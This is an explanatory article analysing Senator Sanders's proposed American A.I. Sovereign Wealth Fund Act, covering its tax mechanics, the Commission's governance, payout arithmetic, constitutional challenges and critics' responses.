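Norway's fund also works very differently from the one Sanders wants. It spreads its money across thousands of companies around the world and generally avoids owning more than 10% of any of them. It can sell shares when the government needs cash, and it doesn't send checks to individual Norwegians. The Fund Act would put half the stock of each large American AI company into one fund, so the fund's value would depend on a single industry. Alaska and Norway show that a government can invest for its public over many decades, but they offer little evidence about whether it can run an industry it half owns.

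### Which companies would pay, and how

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. The test uses receipts, so a company that loses money could still owe the tax. Four kinds of activity count:

- AI data centers
- AI computing infrastructure, such as chips, servers and networking equipment for those centers
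- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros)
- research on advanced robotics, or their manufacture

Sanders describes these as the largest AI companies, but the threshold is low enough that a maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales would qualify alongside Nvidia. The argument from collective knowledge also fits some of these businesses poorly. Nvidia did not need novels to design its chips, although it sells many of those chips to companies that did use novels.

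Companies would pay in newly issued shares, so existing shareholders would keep their stock but own a smaller part of the company. For example, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, and the stake of someone who owned 20 shares would fall from 20% to 10%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to match every later issue. If it gave ten new shares to employees, the fund would receive ten more.

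| | Private holders' shares | Fund's shares | Total | Stake of someone with 20 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10% |
| After ten employee shares | 110 | 110 | 220 | 9.1% |

Under the same rule, a company that sells shares to raise money must give the fund an equal number for free.

Companies would have to issue shares of every class to the fund in proportion, so founders could not keep control through special voting stock. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. At Anthropic, a trust chooses directors through a special class of stock. The fund would receive half of that class, which would weaken the trust.

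The tax would also shrink the worker ownership that Sanders's staff recommended. If employees already held 20% of a company, the new shares would reduce their stake to 10%. If workers chose 45% of the directors and the fund chose half, the other shareholders would choose the remaining 5%. Neither the staff report nor the Fund Act explains how the two plans would fit together.

Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days of the law's enactment. AT&T had nearly two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The AI company could not share a director with an outside business, lend to one, or enter a joint venture with one. An entity in any other line of business could not hold the AI company, so Microsoft's software business could not keep a stake in OpenAI. The bill does not define "held", so it is unclear whether an ordinary investment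 fund could own a few shares. It would also be hard to decide where Google's AI business ends and its search engine begins, since the search engine runs on AI.

### Who would vote the shares

The Commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members, and the Senate would confirm them. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write the lists of candidates, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan.

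| Seat | Who submits the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labor | Senate majority leader |
| Managing public or institutional funds | Speaker of the House |
| AI development or governance | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

The leaders would have to consult the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee about the five specialist seats, but would not have to consult anyone about the commission's chair or vice chair. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A party that controlled both chambers would write all seven lists, but the president would choose from them.

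The Commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so commissioners would have to decide which mattered more when they conflicted. For example, self-driving trucks might prevent deaths on the road but also put drivers out of work. Directors who represent the fund could pursue these goals even if that reduced the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The Commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

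With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all other shareholders voted against it. In practice it might have more power, because some shareholders never vote and at most listed companies the candidates with the most votes win contested board elections. A fund that always voted could often elect the whole board. The bill directs the Commission to win as many seats as its shares allow, so Sanders may be understating the fund's power when he speaks of 50% representation.

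Another clause could stop the Commission from slowing AI down, which is what Sanders most wants it to do. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he said that Americans must have that ability. The clause bars the Commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, so using its votes to slow all of them together could break the rule. If it slowed only one company, rivals would pull ahead.

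### Where the money would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary says that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a year for each of about 340 million people.

The bill does not guarantee it, however. It authorizes Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend the money. Alaska's legislature also decides how much to pay, and the dividend there was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders also hopes the fund will eventually help pay for health care, education and housing, but any money spent on those would leave less for checks.

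A bigger problem is that the fund's $7 trillion would be in stock, and the bill says that no payout shall require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person, leaving it $315 billion short of the 5% payout.

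The Commission could press companies to pay higher dividends. But the fund would own only half of the stock, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The other $350 billion would go to private shareholders, including the oligarchs. The total payout would exceed the nearly $600 billion that analysts expect the United States to invest in AI in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

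The Commission could also choose to sell some stock. The bill only prevents a payout from requiring a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell. Selling $315 billion of shares a year would shrink the fund by 4.5% annually unless prices rose, and would gradually give up the voting power that Sanders values most. Congress could make up the difference from ordinary taxes or borrowing, but then the AI companies would not be paying for most of the checks.

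The payments would also depend on the stock market. In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, Sanders said the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose. But if the shares lost half their value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and the most Congress could appropriate from it would fall to about $500 a person.

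## Objections to public ownership, and the replies

### A tax or a taking

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and Sanders offers shareholders nothing. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that calling the seizure a tax doesn't remove this requirement. If it did, Congress could take over your house and call it a tax "payable in the form of land-use rights". The post particularly stresses control, since Sanders openly wants the votes that come with the shares, while an ordinary tax takes money.

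Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adapted, expected this challenge. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they argue that the taxing power lets the government claim private property without compensation as long as it uses the property for the general welfare. Taxes need not be in cash, either. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake.

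The oyster case is weaker support than it looks. Maryland accepted either 10% of the empty shells or their value in money, but the Fund Act doesn't let companies pay in money. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court said the oysters were different because they had belonged to the state to begin with. Sanders could answer that the raisin program was not a tax and that AI, like the oysters, comes from a public resource. But no court has held that learning from public knowledge makes a company's stock public property.

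Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect opponents to call the levy a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. The bill calls it an excise on AI activity, and excises don't have to be apportioned. But the amount owed depends on a company's stock, not on how much AI business it does, so two companies with the same AI sales could owe very different sums.

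In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service said that companies or their shareholders "may challenge" the plan's constitutionality, but it did not predict who would win. The claim that the plan takes private property without compensation looks strong enough to threaten the whole plan. If that claim succeeded, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion for the stock, roughly what it spends in a year.

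### Whether a president could fire the commissioners

The bill limits the removal of commissioners in the same words that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, as quoted by the National Constitution Center. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down that protection 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise executive power.

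On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the Commission as "modeled on the Federal Reserve", but that resemblance probably won't protect it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court relied on a tradition of shielding monetary policy from politics that goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The Commission would have no role in monetary policy. The Court left open whether some functions fall outside its rule, so the Commission's defenders could argue that voting shares is an ordinary act of ownership and not an executive power. That argument is hard to make for a body inside the Treasury whose job is to impose public goals on an industry.

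Without the protection, a president could fire a commissioner over a single vote. He would still have to choose the replacement from a congressional leader's list and win the Senate's approval, so he could not freely install his own people. But the commissioners in office would know that he could fire them for any reason.

### What the tax would do to investment

*An End to AI Competition*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, predicts that government stakes would "poison the well of innovation" because politics rather than merit would decide where capital goes. It doesn't estimate how much investment would fall. The bill's rule on new shares suggests a more specific drawback.

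Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion after paying the tax, with $500 billion belonging to the fund and $500 billion to private owners. It then sells $100 billion of new stock to build data centers, which makes it worth $1,100 billion. Under the rule, the fund still owns half, which is now worth $550 billion. The new investors won't buy unless their shares are worth the $100 billion they pay, so the earlier private owners are left with $450 billion. They have lost $50 billion to the fund, which put in nothing. The rule would take 50 cents from existing private owners for every dollar a company raised by selling stock. Established companies could borrow or use their profits instead, but a young company with no profits would have fewer choices.

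Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that any forecast about investment is speculative and that AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand the tax, though they concede in a footnote that the tax may affect the future supply of capital. Their case is stronger for existing companies, because a surprise levy can't undo the investment that built them. But founders of new companies would know in advance that they must give up half the company once AI sales passed $200 million. The bill has a rule against escaping the tax by moving a company's legal home abroad, but it would be much harder to collect stock from a company that started in Toronto.

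Another objection, raised in Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, is that the tax would dilute 401(k) accounts and public pension funds and so take from the people it is meant to help. The Federal Reserve's figures on who owns stock suggest that most households would not lose overall. The table is based on the assumptions that ownership of AI companies follows ownership of stock in general, that American households bear the whole $7 trillion loss, and that each has an equal claim on the fund.

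| Households | Share of stock | Loss from dilution | Equal share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 1.1% | $0.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $0.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Richest tenth | 87.3% | $6.1 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

Retirees with large savings have more reason to worry. Eight technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. If all of their value counted as AI, halving it would cut the index by about a fifth. Someone with $200,000 in an index fund would lose about $40,000 at once, in return for a payment of perhaps $1,000 a year that Congress might not approve.

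### How many companies count as AI companies

Axios expects the tax to reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell. (The $1,000 in the headline would be a yearly payment.)

This breadth probably explains most of the gap between two estimates of the fund's size. On 9 June, before the bill's text came out, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion. It didn't name the seven. Half of Nvidia alone, which was worth about $5 trillion, would account for the entire estimate, so the seven were probably AI model developers, with little or none of the chip business included.

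Sanders's $7 trillion figure implies that the companies taxed are worth $14 trillion. He doesn't list them, but a total that large must include chip makers and data center owners, and his bill covers both. Limiting the tax to OpenAI and Anthropic would answer the objection that it is too broad, but would leave a much smaller fund. If each company were worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors expected when the two went public, the fund would receive half of their combined value, or $1 trillion. A 5% payout would then be about $150 a person.

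Axios compares separating AI from a company's other business to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. The bill is also unclear about when the tax is due. One clause says a company owes no tax until it has finished separating, while another says the tax falls due at the 90-day deadline if that comes first. A company that missed the deadline could cite the first clause to delay payment.

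### Who would bear the losses

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would not owe the companies' debts, but a company's losses fall on its shareholders, and the fund would be the largest shareholder.

The losses could be large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and that Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still use other money, as it did for banks in 2008, and would have a stronger motive to do so if voters' checks depended on the company's survival.

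### Owner, regulator and customer

The federal government already regulates AI companies, buys from them, and can sue or prosecute them. *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven, 2026) argues that the government couldn't stay neutral if it also owned them, and compares it to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts.

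Other critics fear what officials could do with AI itself. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and warned of a Chinese-style social credit system, according to Lichtenberg. The Washington Examiner asks what officials who pressed social media companies to remove "disinformation" during the pandemic would do with a giant stake in AI. The Volokh Conspiracy asks progressives whether they want the industry "controlled by the likes of Trump", and that question became harder to answer after *Slaughter*.

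The bill includes safeguards, but they are incomplete. Besides requiring party balance and published votes, it limits conflicts of interest. Commissioners could not own AI stock, could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. The Commission would also publish a yearly report on what its directors did. But if a director pressed managers to change how a chatbot answers questions about an election, there would be no shareholder vote to publish, and the yearly report could omit the matter as confidential company information.

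Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply more convincingly that the government already has power over these companies and uses it less openly. They cite federal directives that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. They argue that a law with published rules would be more predictable for companies than demands from whoever holds office. This supports writing rules for the government's existing powers, but it doesn't show that the government also needs half the stock.

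The fund would also own half of every major competitor. American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because that person could discourage them from competing. The bill forbids the Commission from coordinating rivals' conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the fund's directors must pursue the same goals. Loose enforcement would make it easier for the Commission to slow the whole industry, as Sanders wants, but the worry about competition would remain.

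### Critics who share his diagnosis

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders agree that concentrated power and wealth are the most urgent risk from AI. But in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, they argue that public ownership would give companies more influence over government. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the fund's stake in it, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

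They cite Norway, whose stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener. They say Norway's dependence on those stakes has also held back its climate policy. The example is weaker than they suggest, because Norway earns most of its oil money from its own fields, through taxes and direct ownership, and would depend on oil even if its fund owned no oil shares. They also point to public pension funds, which the law requires to put returns ahead of the public interest. The Fund Act deals with that problem by letting the fund's directors put worker welfare or safety ahead of profit. But Reason objects that companies run against their own financial interests would not stay profitable, and the fund would then fail.

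Schneier and Nathan Sanders would pursue the two goals separately. To raise money, they favor taxes such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy data centers use. To gain influence over the technology, they propose a "public option", AI models that public institutions build and run and that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model trained on appropriately licensed data. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, which limits how much pressure it can put on OpenAI or Anthropic.

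Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that income taxes miss companies that report losses and that excise taxes give the public no say in decisions. Warren's levy would reach companies that lose money, since they still use electricity, but it would not give the public a vote.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) agrees with Sanders that the AI companies took humanity's work, but calls the fund a state bailout of AI monopolies. "Bailout" is a poor description because the tax takes stock from the companies and gives them no money. The word would fit better if the government bought shares in companies that were losing billions. The site also worries, as Schneier does, that Washington would want to prop up the companies' stock prices.

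### What the companies and Trump have offered

The Fund Act cites the industry's proposals as support. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, Anthropic suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Musk called for "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks. In the passages Sanders quotes, neither company offers half its stock, and Musk does not mention stock.

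Sam Altman went to see Sanders on 3 June, two days after the senator's op-ed appeared. According to an Associated Press report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site, Altman said he too wanted the public to hold equity, offered to advocate for "the general idea", and objected only to the 50% figure. Sanders later told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" and that other leading executives were not either. These accounts are compatible, since Altman could support a public stake that shares the profits but oppose one large enough to overrule him.

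Lichtenberg reports that Altman had already been privately pitching a government stake to the Trump administration. On 5 June Trump said that he wanted the public to be partners "in this revolution" and that his economic views and Sanders's were not "that far apart", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. By then his administration had taken or announced stakes or similar rights in more than 20 companies, including Intel. The stakes he was discussing with AI companies would be voluntary. As of July the White House had published no details.

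Axios gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company. The stake would be worth $60 billion, and a 5% yearly payout would be about $9 a person. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to bring non-voting shares or a cut of revenue, and they call the voluntary approach corruption because it lets companies buy off regulation. Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that AI billionaires are open to government ownership because they expect favorable policies worth more than the stock they give up. That trade makes far more sense for the billionaires at 2% than at 50%, so the suspicion applies better to Trump's plan than to Sanders's.

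Polcz and Bearer-Friend write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". Politicians in both parties like the general idea, but they disagree about compulsion and control, which matter most to Sanders. The public may be closer to him. In a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. The article cautions that question wording can affect such results. Support for a new idea may also fall once opponents spend money attacking it.

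### A fund that gains when AI grows

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, yet in his June press release the fund's help with health care, education and housing depends on AI companies continuing to grow rapidly. Reason (2026) found a similar conflict in his choice of Norway's and Alaska's funds as models, since both are financed by oil and gas drilling, which he opposes.

Sanders's other AI bills could reduce the payout from public ownership. If a halt to data centers and a ban on superintelligence cut the companies' value by 40%, the largest payout Congress could approve would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $600. Sanders values control more than the payout, so he would presumably accept the loss. Voters who had come to count on the money might not, and their representatives would decide on both the payout and the ban.

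Any tax on AI, including the energy levy that Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer, gives the government some interest in the industry's growth. But that levy would bring in money as long as existing data centers kept running, even if Congress stopped the construction of new ones. The fund's value would depend on stock prices, which reflect the profits investors expect years from now, so a ban on superintelligence could shrink it as soon as investors thought the ban was likely to pass.
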